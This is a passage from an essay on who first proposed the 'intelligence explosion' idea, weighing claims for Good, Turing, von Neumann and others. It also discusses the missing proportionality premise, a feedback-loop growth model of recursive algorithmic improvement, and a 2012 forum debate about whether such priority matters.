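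Skinner's criticism also applies to Good. When he cited his 1951 review in 1962 and 1965, he read a finished argument back into an earlier sentence of his own. The four elements carry a similar risk, because they describe Good's version of the idea and a test based on them will tend to favour him. We can fairly use them to decide who stated that version first, but they cannot show that Turing's questions about learning and search were less important, or that he tried and failed to answer Good's question.

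### How the verdict depends on the criterion

Whether Good was first depends on what a person has to do to deserve priority.

| Criterion | Strongest candidate | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First to think of it | Unknown | A private letter or note from before 1959 |
| First to say it aloud | Von Neumann in 1949, for machines that build better machines; Good, perhaps in 1958, for intelligence | Whether complexity can stand for intelligence |
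| First to print it | Campbell in 1932, for machines that design better machines; Good in 1959 or 1965, for the explosion | Whether fiction and company reports count |
| First to argue for it in full | Good in 1965 | How much a full argument has to prove |
| First to name it | Good in 1965 | Little, since the phrase is his |
| Most influential | Good | Whether Turing influenced Good |

Even the date of printing, which seems the most objective criterion, depends on what counts as publication. If the IBM report counts, Good was seven years ahead of Minsky. If only books and journals count, then by the publisher's date of 1 January 1966 for his paper, Good was only eight months ahead of Minsky's article of September 1966.

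In *AI Magazine*, Mahendra Prasad credits the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, with the first hypothesis and mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. Condorcet expected human knowledge and faculties to improve each other in a feedback loop. Because this loop improves people, he has priority only if the definition of an intelligence explosion does not require machines.

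Good does not meet a stricter criterion, under which a full argument must also state the premise it depends on. His argument needs something like what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Without such a premise, the gains could shrink at every step. Yudkowsky quotes the thesis and remarks that many people have questioned Good's "unquestionably". By the stricter criterion, Chalmers has a better claim than Good, although Chalmers credited Good with the basic argument.

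Cunningham and colleagues make the missing premise measurable. Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and the more capable systems then find further improvements. Growth speeds up by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1,

where *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when existing algorithms become 1% better, *b* is the change in that rate when AI systems become 1% more capable, and *c* is the gain in capability from algorithms that are 1% better. With *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.8, the sum is 0.78 and the percentage growth rate falls over time. If *b* rises to 1, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates. Machines improve machines in both cases, but only the second has the self-sustaining acceleration that Good took for granted.

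Two papers cite Good, but neither treats his argument as complete. One roughly estimates that for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. It puts the actual figure at about 9% and rising. The other, by Chan and colleagues, considers what might happen if AI took over all of this research. In its model, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided that past returns to research continue and nothing else holds progress back.

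The two papers also define an intelligence explosion differently. Chan and colleagues define it as years of progress compressed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. If AI progress became ten times faster and then stayed at that speed, it would meet the first definition but not the second. The two papers therefore don't credit Good with quite the same idea.

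Good's strongest claim to credit is his influence, though this varies by field. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good for the general claim but trace the economics of recursive self-improvement to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and co-authors and a 2023 report by Tom Davidson. An economist could build on that work without relying on Good or Turing.

### Whether priority matters

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on digital money, doubted that Muehlhauser's timeline was worth the time it had taken. In a comment on 1 April 2012, he wrote that most readers of the site probably had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first had an idea about the singularity did not seem to help anyone work out how to make it go well. He added that he might be missing the point and asked Muehlhauser to explain.

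Muehlhauser answered that the search had taken him little time because research assistants had done most of the work. He said it had reduced hero worship, shown how often people reach the same conclusions independently, and offered a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, though he admitted he had found none.

Wei Dai was right that the origin of an argument does not affect whether it is sound. Good's fourth and fifth steps need the same missing premises whether he thought of those steps himself or heard them from Turing. Muehlhauser admitted that he had found no new ideas, which also supports Wei Dai, at least about the practical value of that search.

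Muehlhauser's point about independent conclusions is better, but his timeline cannot establish how often people reach them, because it does not show how many people considered the question. Another commenter, Dmytry, objected that the list was cherry-picked because it left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, when the timeline ends. Dmytry replied that people rarely criticise an idea explicitly until it becomes popular. Ten authors predicting an intelligence explosion before 1993 would be impressive if twenty people had considered the question, but much less so if a thousand had and most had dismissed the idea without writing about it.

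Accurate attribution matters when writers cite Turing and Good together as support for the same conclusion. If two eminent people reached it independently, their agreement would be somewhat better evidence than the opinion of one. If Good got the idea from Turing, his agreement would add little. And if Turing predicted only that machines would surpass people and take control, his authority does not support the claim that machines will design ever better machines.
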